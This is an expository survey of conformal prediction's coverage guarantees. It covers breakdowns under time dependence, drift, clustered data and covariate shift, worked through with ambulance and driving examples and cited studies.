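# Conformal prediction coverage when data are not exchangeable, and in hazardous subgroups

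## What conformal prediction guarantees, and what it assumes

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives a set of possible outcomes for each of a model's predictions. The set contains the true outcome with a probability the user chose beforehand, such as 90%. It is usually an interval for a numerical outcome and a list of labels for a classifier. The method works with any model, including an opaque neural network, and assumes nothing about the shape of the data's distribution. A poor model produces large sets, but they still contain the true outcome with the chosen probability. The method requires the cases used for calibration and the cases it meets later to be interchangeable in a precise sense, a condition that often fails in practice. The probability is also an average over all cases, so when it is 90% overall, it may be higher or lower for a particular kind of case.

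*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the method to work that Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik published in 1998. Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the framework in a 2005 book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. The full version refits the model for every candidate outcome of every new case, which usually takes too much computation. Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the split version in 2002. It fits the model once and holds back some labelled data to measure the errors, which leaves fewer cases for fitting. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes split conformal prediction as the most widely used form.

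### The split algorithm

The procedure has four steps.

1. Fit the model on one part of the data and choose a nonconformity score s(x, y). This is a number that measures how badly a candidate outcome y fits the model's prediction for the input x; larger means worse.
2. Compute the score of each of n labelled cases that played no part in the fitting. These cases form the calibration set.
3. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the allowed miss rate, 1 − α is the nominal level, and the brackets mean rounding up. If k comes out larger than n, the threshold is infinite.
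4. For a new input, keep every candidate outcome that scores no higher than the threshold.

As an invented example, suppose a model predicts how many minutes an ambulance will take to reach a caller, and the score is the absolute error. On nine past calls outside the training data, the sorted errors were 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 11 minutes. With α = 0.2, k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, and the eighth smallest error is 7. If the model predicts 12 minutes for a new call, the 80% interval includes every time within 7 minutes of that prediction, from 5 to 19 minutes. At a nominal level of 90%, k rises to 9 and the interval widens to 1 to 23 minutes. At 95%, k would be 10, but there is no tenth score, so the method has to include every possible time. A finite interval requires at least 9 calibration cases at 90%, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%.

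The "+1" in the formula matters in small samples. With ten calibration cases, the ordinary 90% sample quantile is the ninth smallest score, and a new score from the same source falls at or below it with probability 9/11, or about 82%. With the "+1", the quantile is the tenth smallest score, which raises the probability to 10/11, or about 91%.

Classification works the same way. In Angelopoulos and Bates's example, an image classifier outputs an estimated probability for each class, and the score of a class is one minus that estimate. They suggest about 500 fresh images for calibration. With exactly 500 images and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 451st smallest score, and the prediction set for a new image contains every class whose estimated probability is at least one minus the threshold. The set may contain a single class for an easy photograph and several for a blurred one.

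The choice of score determines how useful the sets are, but not whether they reach the nominal coverage level. The absolute error gives an interval of the same width for every input. If the analyst divides the error by an estimate of the local spread, the interval widens where the data are noisier. A bad score makes the sets less precise. Angelopoulos and Bates observe that if the scores are random noise, the set is a random sample of the labels, large enough to reach 90% coverage.

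### Exchangeability, and why the coverage holds

A sequence of random variables is exchangeable if reordering it never changes its joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, even though they are dependent because no item can be drawn twice. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give an example that fits neither description. Two binary variables take the values (0, 1) and (1, 0) with probability 3/8 each, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) with probability 1/8 each. Swapping the variables does not change these probabilities, so the variables are exchangeable, but they are dependent because the second differs from the first with probability 3/4.

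Exchangeability permits dependence but rules out any influence of position. Every member of the sequence must have the same distribution, and no member may resemble its neighbours more than it resembles the rest. Daily temperatures fail the second requirement even in a stable climate, because today's temperature is more like yesterday's than like one from last month, and shuffling the record would destroy that pattern. Barber and Pananjady (2025) point out in *Predictive inference for time series* that even short-range dependence in time strongly violates exchangeability.

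To prove coverage, let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the new case's true outcome, which is unknown when the prediction is made. Suppose for now that no two scores are equal.

1. By construction, the set contains the true outcome exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is no larger than the k-th smallest of S₁, …, Sₙ.
2. This happens exactly when at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below Sₙ₊₁, in other words when Sₙ₊₁ ranks k-th or lower among all n + 1 scores.
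3. Take any rank j. Exactly one of the n + 1 scores holds it. Under exchangeability each of the n + 1 positions is equally likely to be the holder, so Sₙ₊₁ has rank j with probability 1/(n+1).
4. Adding up the ranks from 1 to k gives a probability of k/(n+1). Because k is (n+1)(1 − α) rounded up, this is at least 1 − α, and it exceeds 1 − α by less than 1/(n+1).

Ties among the scores can only push the probability up, so the lower bound survives them and the upper bound may not.

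Only the third step of the proof uses exchangeability. The other steps hold for any list of numbers. Coverage is the probability that the new score is among the k lowest. If the roads ice over after the nine ambulance calls, the next error is more likely to rank near the top. If it lands in the top two of the ten ranks 40% of the time instead of 20%, the 80% interval covers 60% of the time. Strictly, the proof requires only that the last score's rank be uniform, and exchangeability is the natural condition that ensures this.

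The scores have to be exchangeable as well as the raw data, and an analyst can break this condition by accident. If the calibration cases were also used to train the model, its errors on them will tend to be too small, so its error on a new case will tend to rank too high. Angelopoulos and colleagues include a subtler mistake in their exercises. An analyst compares two fitted models on the calibration set, keeps the one with the lower error, and then uses the same set to compute its threshold. The guarantee no longer holds, even though the data are exchangeable, because the calibration scores influenced the choice of model and the new score did not.

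The same argument can also be read as a hypothesis test. The p-value for a candidate outcome y is one plus the number of calibration scores at least as large as the score of y, all divided by n + 1. It tests the hypothesis that the new case, with y as its outcome, is exchangeable with the calibration cases. The conformal set consists of the candidates whose p-value exceeds α.

### Four meanings of "90% coverage"

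The proof establishes marginal coverage, the probability that the prediction set contains the outcome, averaged over calibration sets and test cases together. If a thousand hospitals each drew their own calibration set and made a prediction for one new patient with a 90% coverage target, about 900 of the prediction sets would contain the true outcome. But a real hospital uses one calibration set for thousands of patients and wants to know how well predictions based on that set will perform.

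That quantity is training-conditional coverage, the coverage over new cases for the one calibration set actually drawn. It varies from one calibration set to another, and its distribution is known exactly when the data are independent and identically distributed, without ties. Replacing each score with the share of the population that scores no higher gives n uniform numbers between 0 and 1, and the threshold's coverage is the k-th smallest of them. It therefore follows the Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution, a result that *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) credits to Vovk (2012).

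For n = 100 and α = 0.1, k is 91 and true coverage follows a Beta(91, 10) distribution, with a mean of 91/101 (about 0.90) and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. About 45% of calibration sets give a true coverage below 90%, and between 5% and 6% give less than 85%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the marginal guarantee fixes only the mean of this distribution; the lower tail determines how often a calibration set gives coverage far below the nominal level. The spread shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With 1,000 calibration cases, the standard deviation is just under one point. With the nine ambulance calls and a nominal level of 80%, it is 12 points, so that interval gives little assurance about coverage on future calls.

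For users who want more protection, Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to choose a stricter nominal level so that coverage reaches the original target with high probability over the draw of the calibration set. The stricter level makes the prediction sets wider. With 100 independent calibration cases, using the 95th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 91st gives a true coverage of at least 90% for about 94% of calibration sets.

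Exchangeability alone does not ensure that coverage given a particular calibration set is close to 90%. Suppose 100 patients are drawn at random for calibration from a register of exactly 101. The 101 are exchangeable, so the marginal coverage for the remaining patient is 91/101. But the calibration set determines who that patient is, so coverage given that set is either 0 or 1. Full conformal prediction can have a similar problem even when the data are independent. For any distribution in which no single input value has positive probability, Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score that keeps marginal coverage at or above 1 − α. With this score, however, full conformal prediction misses essentially every future case in close to a fraction α of training samples. They describe the score as highly degenerate, and practical scores will usually behave better.

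Group-conditional coverage is the coverage among members of a specified group, such as callers in rural districts. Marginal coverage is the average of the group coverages, weighted by group size, so overall coverage can be 90% while coverage in a small group is far lower. The method does not prevent this because the rank argument relies on the new case's score being exchangeable with the calibration scores, which holds for a case drawn from the whole population. If we know the case comes from a rural district, its score is still compared with scores from the whole population, and its rank may no longer be uniform, even without any shift over time.

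Long-run coverage is the fraction of time steps in one sequence at which the prediction set contained the outcome, so it involves no probability. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, require an online method to keep this fraction within a stated distance of the nominal level on every possible sequence of data. Split conformal prediction is not guaranteed to meet this requirement. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), an online method that widens its sets after a miss and narrows them after a hit, can meet it when the scores are bounded.

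A forecaster can meet the long-run coverage requirement with useless predictions. Returning every possible outcome on nine days out of ten and the empty set on the tenth gives exactly 90% coverage in the long run on any data. The requirement can also be too strict. A method whose probability of coverage is exactly 90% at each step, given everything that came before, will still miss about 100 times in 1,000 steps, give or take 9 or 10. A tight enough limit on the long-run fraction therefore forces the method to depart from 90% at individual steps.

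All four quantities count every miss equally, but users often cannot. A hazardous subgroup is a group of cases in which harm is more likely, or a missed outcome does more harm, than in the population. Cardiac arrests are such a group among ambulance calls. If the ambulance arrives later than the upper end of the interval, a patient in cardiac arrest may die, while a patient with a sprained ankle would wait longer.

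## Dependence in time and drift: how much coverage can be lost

When cases arrive in order, dependence or drift can break exchangeability. A storm that slows every ambulance for an afternoon creates dependence, and a bridge closing for good creates drift because all later journeys take longer. Coverage can fall by a fraction of a percentage point or by nearly the whole 90%.

### A bound from swapping the new case with an old one

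Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a bound on the loss of coverage that makes no assumption about the data. In their method, the analyst gives each of the n past cases a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, with larger weights for cases expected to resemble the new one. The new case has weight 1. Dividing each weight by the total, w₁ + … + wₙ + 1, gives the shares w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ₊₁. The threshold is the smallest value for which the calibration scores at or below it have shares totaling at least 1 − α. If the shares of all the calibration scores total less than that, the threshold is infinite. When every weight is 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

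Let S = (S₁, …, Sₙ₊₁) be the scores in order, with the new case's score last, and let Sⁱ be the same list after the new score and the i-th score change places. Let d(S, Sⁱ) be the total variation distance between the distributions of the two lists, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The coverage gap, meaning the nominal level minus the actual coverage, is at most

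w̃₁ d(S, S¹) + w̃₂ d(S, S²) + … + w̃ₙ d(S, Sⁿ).

If the data are exchangeable, swapping a past case with the test case doesn't change the joint distribution, so every distance is zero and no coverage is lost. A past case from a completely different distribution can have a distance of 1, which adds its full weight to the bound on lost coverage.

The proof is short.

1. Call a position in a list "high" if its score exceeds the weighted (1 − α) quantile of all n + 1 scores. The high positions together hold a share of at most α, whatever the scores are.
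2. Suppose the prediction set misses the new outcome, so that Sₙ₊₁ lies above the threshold. In the list Sⁱ this score sits at position i, and position i is high. This step works because no past case has a larger weight than the new one.
3. The probability of a miss is therefore at most the probability that position i is high in Sⁱ. This is true for every i, so it is also true of the average over i, with the shares as weights. Replacing Sⁱ with S changes each probability by at most d(S, Sⁱ).
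4. In S itself, that average is the expected share of the high positions, which is at most α. The miss rate is thus at most α plus the sum above.

The third step compares S with Sⁱ under the same weights, so the analyst must fix the weights before seeing the scores. Suppose someone looks at 1,000 exchangeable scores and gives weight 1 to the 100 smallest and weight 0 to the rest. The 90% threshold is then the 91st smallest of the 1,000, and coverage is 91/1,001, or about 9%, even though every distance in the bound is zero. Weights may depend on information fixed beforehand, such as a case's place in the sequence. If the weights are random, Barber and colleagues show that the bound still holds with distances conditional on the weights. Density-ratio weights, which depend on the inputs, need a different argument.

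### A changepoint, worked through

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 independent past cases and multiplies the weight by 0.99 for each step back in time. Suppose also that the distribution changed abruptly 100 steps ago, so that the last 100 cases have the same distribution as the new case and the 900 before them may be arbitrarily different. Only the old cases add to the bound on the coverage gap, and they add at most their share of the total weight, which is about 0.36. A nominal 90% interval therefore loses at most 36 points and has at least 54% coverage. If the change came 300 steps ago, the old cases' share is about 0.05, and coverage is at least 85%.

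For a clean change like this one, a direct argument gives a much better bound. Lowering the old scores can only lower the threshold, so coverage is lowest when every old score lies below every recent one. The old scores then supply 0.36 of the 0.90 share that must lie at or below the threshold. The other 0.54 must come from the recent scores, whose total share is 0.64, so coverage is at least 0.54/0.64, or about 84%.

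| Change | Weights | Share of old cases | Minimum coverage, swap bound | Minimum coverage, direct argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps ago | equal | 0.90 | 0% | 1% |
| 100 steps ago | 0.99 per step | 0.36 | 54% | 84% |
| 300 steps ago | equal | 0.70 | 20% | 67% |
| 300 steps ago | 0.99 per step | 0.05 | 85% | 89% |

The direct argument gives a limit on the miss rate that is a multiple of α, whereas the swap bound adds a term to α, and the difference matters most when α is small. At a nominal level of 98%, with the change 300 steps ago, the limit is about 7% from the swap bound and about 2.1% from the direct argument. Barber and colleagues also prove a multiplicative bound, under the stronger assumption that the data follow a contamination model.

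The decaying weights effectively shrink the calibration set. The 1,000 past weights add up to about 99, so the new case holds a share of just over 1%, as it would with 99 equally weighted cases. A 99% interval is therefore infinite, however long the record grows. Precision falls less, because the effective sample size is about 199. This is the square of the weights' sum divided by the sum of their squares, a measure that Barber and colleagues use in one experiment. If the data had not changed, true coverage would vary between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 2 points, instead of 1 with equal weights.

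Gradual drift gives a similar trade-off. Suppose the cases are independent, and each step back in time adds at most ε to the total variation distance between a past case and the new one. The coverage gap is then at most 2ε/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the factor by which the weights shrink with each step back. With ε = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.99, this bound is 2 percentage points, compared with 10 for 1,000 equally weighted cases. A smaller ρ lowers the bound further but reduces the effective sample size. Giving every past case a weight of zero removes the loss but makes every interval infinite. The analyst has to choose ρ without knowing ε, whereas ACI reacts to misses as they occur.

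Barber and colleagues tested the weights on simulated series of 2,000 points at a nominal level of 90%, using full conformal prediction with a linear model. When the true relationship changed abruptly after steps 500 and 1,500, equal weights gave 83.5% coverage and the 0.99 weights gave 88.4%. Using the same decay to fit the model as well gave 90.6%, with intervals about 30% narrower than with equal weights, because a model that discounts old data makes smaller errors after a change. Since such a model treats cases differently according to their place in the sequence, the method keeps the guarantee by swapping the new case with a randomly chosen past case before fitting. On data with no change, the weights widened the intervals by only 2% to 3%.

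They then predicted electricity transfers between two Australian states at 3,444 time points from 1996 to 1999. Coverage was 85.2% with equal weights and 89.0% with the decaying weights. After they randomly shuffled the data, equal weights gave 89.9%, so the order of the data had caused the shortfall. All these figures are averages over time. With equal weights, most of the shortfall on the electricity data came in one long stretch in the middle, when the transfers were noisier. In the simulation, coverage with equal weights dropped steeply after each change.

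### A tighter bound for independent scores

Total variation distance accounts for every event, but coverage depends only on whether the new score falls below a threshold. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (Paul and Kuchibhotla, 2026) replaces it with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution functions. If the calibration scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution and the new score is an independent draw from another, the coverage gap is at most the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two distributions. The swap bound here is about twice the total variation distance, which is never smaller than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance.

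Suppose the errors are normal around zero and become 10% larger after calibration on a large set. The 90% interval then covers 86.5% of outcomes, a loss of 3.5 points. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound is 4.6 points and the swap bound about 9. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov and total variation distances are equal here, so the first bound is smaller only because it omits the factor of two. Paul and Kuchibhotla give an extreme example in which the distances differ. The m calibration scores are constants evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and the new score is uniform on that range. Every total variation distance is 1, so the swap bound is useless. They prove that the coverage loss is nevertheless at most 3/(2m) with a slightly more cautious threshold.

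They also give a bound for calibration scores that are independent but differ in distribution, which suits drift. For dependent scores, they return to total variation and compare the original list with a random choice among all its swapped versions. This is never worse than averaging the distances to each swapped version, but it does not solve the problem that dependence creates for swaps.

### Series that are stationary but dependent

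In a stationary series, which has no drift, any two stretches of equal length have the same joint distribution. If scores depend on their neighbours, however, the swap bound can be far larger than the actual loss of coverage. Swapping the newest score with a much older one puts both beside neighbours they do not match. This mismatch is easy to detect, so the distance between the original and swapped lists is large, and lengthening the series does not reduce it. The actual loss of coverage does shrink as the series grows, because a long series contains many separate stretches whose scores together approximate the distribution of the new score.

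Dependence in the raw data need not carry over to the scores. Barber and colleagues describe a linear regression in which the inputs form a time series but the noise is independent. If two cases are swapped, the distance between the original and swapped data never vanishes as n grows, but the distance between the corresponding lists of residuals shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

For dependent scores, a more useful measure is the mixing coefficient β(τ). It is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of two parts of the series τ steps apart and the joint distribution they would have if they were independent. The mixing time is, roughly, the gap at which this distance becomes small. Barber and Pananjady report that Oliveira and colleagues (2024) bounded the coverage loss of split conformal prediction at order (mixing time/n)^(1/2), up to logarithmic factors.

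A simulation by Barber and Pananjady suggests that the true loss is smaller. They generated noise in which each value is the sum of t + 1 consecutive independent normal draws, so values up to t steps apart share some draws and values further apart are independent. The prediction model was the true regression function, and the score was the absolute error. Over a million trials at each setting, the loss appeared to grow in proportion to t/n, with no square root.

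The explanation relies on exchanging whole blocks of the series, with a gap between them. With ten scores and a gap of five, one list is scores 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, which ends with the newest score, and the other is scores 9, 10, 1, 2 and 3. Each list has a run of two consecutive scores and then a run of three, with five scores missing between the runs. If the series is stationary and its dependence fades over five steps, the two lists have nearly the same distribution. The switch coefficient is the total variation distance between two such lists, averaged over the choice of the score that ends the second one.

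If the model is fitted on separate data and uses only the current input, the coverage loss is at most τ/(n+1) plus the switch coefficient for gap τ, with τ chosen to minimize the sum. The first term accounts for deleting τ scores, which can move the new score's rank by at most τ places. For a stationary series, the switch coefficient is at most 2β(τ).

In the moving-average series with t = 10 and n = 1,000, a gap of 10 makes the coefficient zero, so the coverage loss is at most 10/1,001, or about 1 percentage point. The square-root rate would give about 10 points, ignoring constants and logarithms. The swap bound exceeds 30 points, even for a much longer series. This follows from the last two scores alone, because their underlying errors have a correlation of 10/11 in the true order but are independent after one is swapped with a distant case.

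Barber and Pananjady also construct stationary series whose coverage loss is at least (1 − α)/4 times the mixing bound. At a nominal level of 90%, a bound of this form could therefore be at most about 4.4 times smaller. A model that uses the last L observations adds roughly L/n to the loss. Training the model on an earlier part of the same series adds another term, because the first calibration scores depend on the training data. These results apply to unmodified split conformal prediction and help explain why it often works well on time series.

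The results concern marginal coverage, so misses can still occur in runs. With t = 10 and a long calibration series, the 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the prediction. If the latest error was 2 standard deviations, the next interval has about a 34% chance of containing the outcome.

### Choosing what counts as one case

Driving logs and patient records contain a different kind of dependence. Measurements within one drive share the same road and weather, but they may be nearly independent of measurements from another drive. If whole drives are exchangeable, the analyst can give each drive a single score and apply the rank argument to drives, and the coverage guarantee then holds despite the dependence within each drive.

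*Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) uses this approach to put a lower limit on the distance between an automated car and other road users. At each planning moment, the system predicts how much clearance its chosen path will leave. Each moment's score is the predicted clearance minus a conservative measure of the actual clearance, and a drive's score is the highest of these scores. Subtracting the conformal threshold from each prediction gives a lower limit that, with 90% probability, holds at every evaluated moment of a new drive.

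The data came from 300 drives in Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, half of them used for calibration. With a single traffic forecast, the method had to subtract 1.43 metres, and the limit held in 93.3% of the test drives. When the system instead averaged the clearance over the worst 10% of its simulated futures, the correction fell to 0.03 metres and the limit held in 96.7%. However, each drive supplied only one planning moment, so the experiment did not test how the method handles dependence within a drive. In a separate simulation, for which the paper claims no guarantee, the car replanned 5,409 times in 50 scenarios, or about 108 times in each. The worst error over that many moments is at least as large as the error at any one of them, so the correction would probably have to grow.

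A set of 150 drives provides only 150 calibration cases, however many moments the drives contain. The 99% threshold is then the largest of the 150 scores, and the 99.5% threshold is infinite. Smaller sets can also give unstable corrections. When Chang and Ahmed calibrated each city separately on 50 drives, the correction with a single forecast was 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh and 2.70 metres in Singapore. A few very large errors determined the Singapore result.

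Users who need a limit that holds at a typical moment, rather than throughout a drive, can pick one moment at random from each calibration drive. This gives coverage for a random moment of a new drive. The calibration set still has one case per drive.

Pooling all the moments gives a much larger n, but the pooled scores are not exchangeable with a score from a new drive, so the exact guarantee is lost. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, calculates that when there are many independent clusters of m members each, clustering multiplies the variance of training-conditional coverage by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two members of a cluster in whether their scores fall below the population's 90% quantile. Dividing n by this factor gives an effective sample size. With 150 drives of 100 moments each and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 20.8, so the 15,000 scores have an effective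 sample size of about 720. Adding more moments per drive could never raise that above 150/0.2 = 750. If the scores within each drive are identical, the effective sample size is exactly 150, which agrees with the idealised model in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*.

The ordinary correlation between scores is a poor substitute for ρ. Noonan constructs pairs whose scores have zero correlation but for which ρ is 4/9 at the 90% level, so the variance of coverage is 44% higher than the score correlation implies. The effective size also depends on the nominal level. In one collection of documents, about 1,000 rows gave the same precision as 217 independent rows for estimating the median and 621 for the 95th percentile. These figures describe precision when there are many clusters. They do not restore the coverage guarantee, and average coverage can also shift slightly.

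Few studies measure the effect on coverage itself. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) calibrated a detector of pictures that break the rules for identity photographs, using 760 to 1,020 face images of 55 people. Coverage of the non-compliant images was 92% when each person was limited to three calibration images, and also 92% with a random subsample of the same size that ignored who was in the picture. The comparison is weak because the random subsample also averaged about three images per person, so both sets had much the same clustering. The paper leaves a person-level guarantee to future work.

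Treating drives as units does not remove drift between them. Suppose a car has a record of 150 drives, and a software update changed its behaviour 50 drives ago. Weights that shrink by a factor of 0.95 per drive leave the drives before the update with about 7% of the total weight, so the swap bound on lost coverage is about 7 points. But the weights, including the new drive's, add up to only about 20, which is too little for a finite 95% threshold.

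## Changes in the population, and reweighting as a repair

Even when cases are independent and nothing drifts over time, coverage can fall if a model is used on a different population. For example, an ambulance service that calibrated its forecasts in a city may take over the surrounding countryside, or one hospital may adopt another's model. The possible repairs depend on which part of the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes has changed.

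### Kinds of shift

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the distribution of outcomes for a given input does not. For example, the enlarged ambulance service receives more calls from remote addresses, but a journey to a given address at a given hour takes as long as before. The relation between input and outcome can also change, for example when roadworks slow every journey. Weights based on the inputs cannot correct for this, because the inputs may have the same distribution as before.

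The proportions of groups in a population may also change while nothing changes within any group. This subpopulation shift is a kind of covariate shift if the input identifies the group. Otherwise it can change the relation between the recorded input and the outcome. For example, if volunteer crews are slower than professional ones and the call record omits the type of crew, calls with identical records will take longer on average when the share of volunteer crews rises.

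Label shift is the reverse of covariate shift. The frequency of each outcome changes, but the distribution of inputs for a given outcome stays the same, as when an epidemic makes influenza more common without changing its symptoms. Angelopoulos and colleagues handle both shifts by weighting each calibration case according to how much more likely it is in the new population.

### Why more hard cases lower coverage

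Suppose the absolute error of the ambulance forecasts is spread evenly between 0 and 10 minutes for city calls, and between 0 and 20 minutes for rural calls. The calibration set is very large, and 80% of it comes from the city. The 90% threshold is then 10 minutes, which covers every city call and half of the rural ones:

0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%.

After the expansion, half of the calls are rural. The errors within each group have the same distribution as before, but the 10-minute threshold now covers only 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75% of calls. The 15-point loss is the 30-point rise in the rural share multiplied by the 50-point difference in coverage between the groups. It also equals the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the old and new score distributions, so the bound on lost coverage based on that distance is exact here. A shift towards easy cases raises coverage. If rural calls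 had fallen to 10%, coverage would have risen to 95% and the intervals would have been wider than necessary.

A threshold of 16 minutes restores average coverage to 90% in the new mixture. It covers every city call but only 80% of rural calls, which is still 10 points short of the target.

### Weighted conformal prediction

An analyst who knows the new proportions can find the 16-minute threshold without observing any new outcomes, by giving each rural calibration score a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each city score a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. These weights are density ratios: how many times as likely an input is in deployment as in calibration. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended the idea to any kind of input and proved that it restores coverage.

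Let w(x) be the density ratio at input x. For a new case with input x, the method gives calibration case i the share

pᵢ(x) = w(Xᵢ) / [w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)],

and gives the new case itself the share

pₙ₊₁(x) = w(x) / [w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)].

The shares add up to 1. The method places each pᵢ(x) at the score of its calibration case and places pₙ₊₁(x) at infinity, because the unknown new score could be arbitrarily large. As with the weights for drift, the threshold is the (1 − α) quantile of this weighted distribution.

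The proof follows the rank argument for ordinary conformal prediction, except that the chances are no longer equal. We again assume that no two scores are equal.

1. Imagine learning all n + 1 cases, including their outcomes, without learning which of them is the new one.
2. Let f be the density of a calibration case. The new case has density w × f, because only the inputs have changed in distribution. The likelihood of any particular ordering is therefore the product of f over all the cases, multiplied by the ratio w of the case in last place.
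3. That product is the same for every ordering. Each case is therefore the new one with probability proportional to its density ratio, and these probabilities are the shares defined above.
4. The new score thus falls at or below the (1 − α) quantile of the n + 1 weighted scores with probability at least 1 − α. Moving the new score's share to infinity can only raise the threshold, so coverage is still at least 1 − α. Averaging over all possible collections of cases gives the marginal guarantee.

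Density ratios depend on the inputs, unlike the fixed weights for drift. The new case has its own ratio as its weight instead of 1, so the threshold can differ from one new case to the next.

The guarantee requires the true density ratio up to a constant factor, which cancels in the shares. It also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of input that occurs in deployment must be possible in calibration. If the calibration set came from a source with no rural calls, no weights could make it represent them.

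If the analyst estimates the ratio on separate data and gets it wrong, coverage still reaches 1 − α in a hypothetical population whose inputs follow the estimated ratio. Coverage in the actual population can fall below 1 − α by at most the total variation distance between the two input distributions. For example, if the analyst believes that 40% of calls are rural when 50% are, the shortfall is at most 10 percentage points. The threshold in this case is 15 minutes, which covers 87.5% of calls, 2.5 points below the target.

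### Large ratios force infinite sets

The set is infinite when the new case's share of the total weight exceeds α, because the calibration scores then have less than 1 − α of the weight. At a nominal level of 90%, this happens when w(x) is more than a ninth of the sum of the calibration ratios. These ratios average about 1, so with 1,000 calibration cases the threshold for w(x) is about 111. At a nominal level of 99%, it is about 10.

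Suppose one of 100 calibration calls is rural, matching the population they came from, but half of all deployment calls are rural. The ratio of deployment frequency to calibration frequency is 50 for a rural call and about 0.5 for a city call, so the 100 calibration ratios add up to 100. A new rural call then has 50/150, or one third, of the total weight. Its 90% interval is infinite because that share exceeds 10%. A finite interval would need about 450 calibration calls, including four or five rural ones.

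A better score cannot avoid this. In *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, Li (2026) assumed a known density ratio and considered all rules that guarantee coverage whenever each case in the collection is the new one with probability proportional to its ratio. Among these, the rule with the smallest expected length is weighted conformal prediction with the score 1/f(y | x), where f(y | x) is the density of the outcome given the input, together with a random draw that makes coverage exactly 1 − α. The density ratio affects the threshold but not the order in which outcomes enter the set.

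Li's formula implies that when the new case's share p exceeds α, the optimal set has probability 1 − α/p of including even the outcomes that fit worse than every calibration case. For the rural call, this probability is 1 − 0.1/(1/3), or 70%. If the outcome has no upper limit, the set's expected length is infinite, as it is under every other rule with the same guarantee. Finite sets would require more calibration cases of the rare kind, or stronger assumptions about the data.

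In practice f(y | x) is an estimate, but errors in it do less harm than errors in the ratio. Li shows that a poor estimate of f, fitted on separate data, can make the prediction sets larger but leaves coverage exact.

### Estimating the ratio

Sometimes the ratio is known by design, for example when a survey oversamples one group or when the system's own selection rule causes the shift. Otherwise the analyst has to estimate it. Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from deployment inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability q of coming from deployment, the estimated ratio is q/(1 − q), up to a constant. This requires a sample of deployment inputs but not their outcomes.

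They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They used a quarter of the data to fit a linear model and another quarter to calibrate it. They then drew a shifted test set from the remaining half, favouring certain values of two of the five inputs. Over 5,000 random splits at a nominal level of 90%, unweighted coverage averaged 90.2% on unshifted data and 82.2% on shifted data. Weighting by the true ratios raised coverage on the shifted data to 90.8%. Weighting by estimated ratios gave 91.0%, whether the classifier was a logistic regression or a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. Weighting made coverage vary more from split to split. Coverage varied just as much under unweighted calibration with the same effective sample size, so the smaller effective sample explains the extra variation.

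This was an easy test, with only five input variables and a shift of exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. Even so, in about 2% of cases the random forest gave a probability of 1 that a data point came from the shifted set. This implies an infinite ratio, so the researchers had to restrict the forest's probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

With more inputs, the classifier can separate the two samples perfectly, and the weights become useless. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes this failure in models that flag harmful requests to chatbots. Each of the four safety classifiers represents a prompt as an embedding, a list of 768 to 4,096 numbers, and the calibration set had only 300 prompts. For three of them, a logistic regression on the embeddings separated calibration prompts from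 shifted prompts without error, so every calibration prompt got an estimated ratio close to zero. The software kept ratios between 0.1 and 10 for stability, so it raised them all to 0.1, and the resulting equal weights contained no information about the shift.

The effective sample size, the usual diagnostic, was misleading here. It was close to its maximum of 300, which normally indicates mild weights. The software also gave each new prompt a weight of 1 instead of its own ratio. With 300 weights of 0.1, this turned the 90% threshold into the 93% quantile of the calibration scores, which raised coverage slightly for a reason unrelated to the shift. Without these two departures from the original method, nearly all the weight would have been at infinity and the sets would have contained both labels, which an operator would have noticed.

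For one classifier, Leong repeated the procedure on two random samples of unshifted prompts. The logistic regression distinguished them with 94% accuracy on the prompts used to fit it, but did about as well as chance on held-out prompts. It had overfitted the samples, which is easy when there are more dimensions than prompts. Testing the estimator on held-out inputs would reveal overfitting, but not a true lack of overlap.

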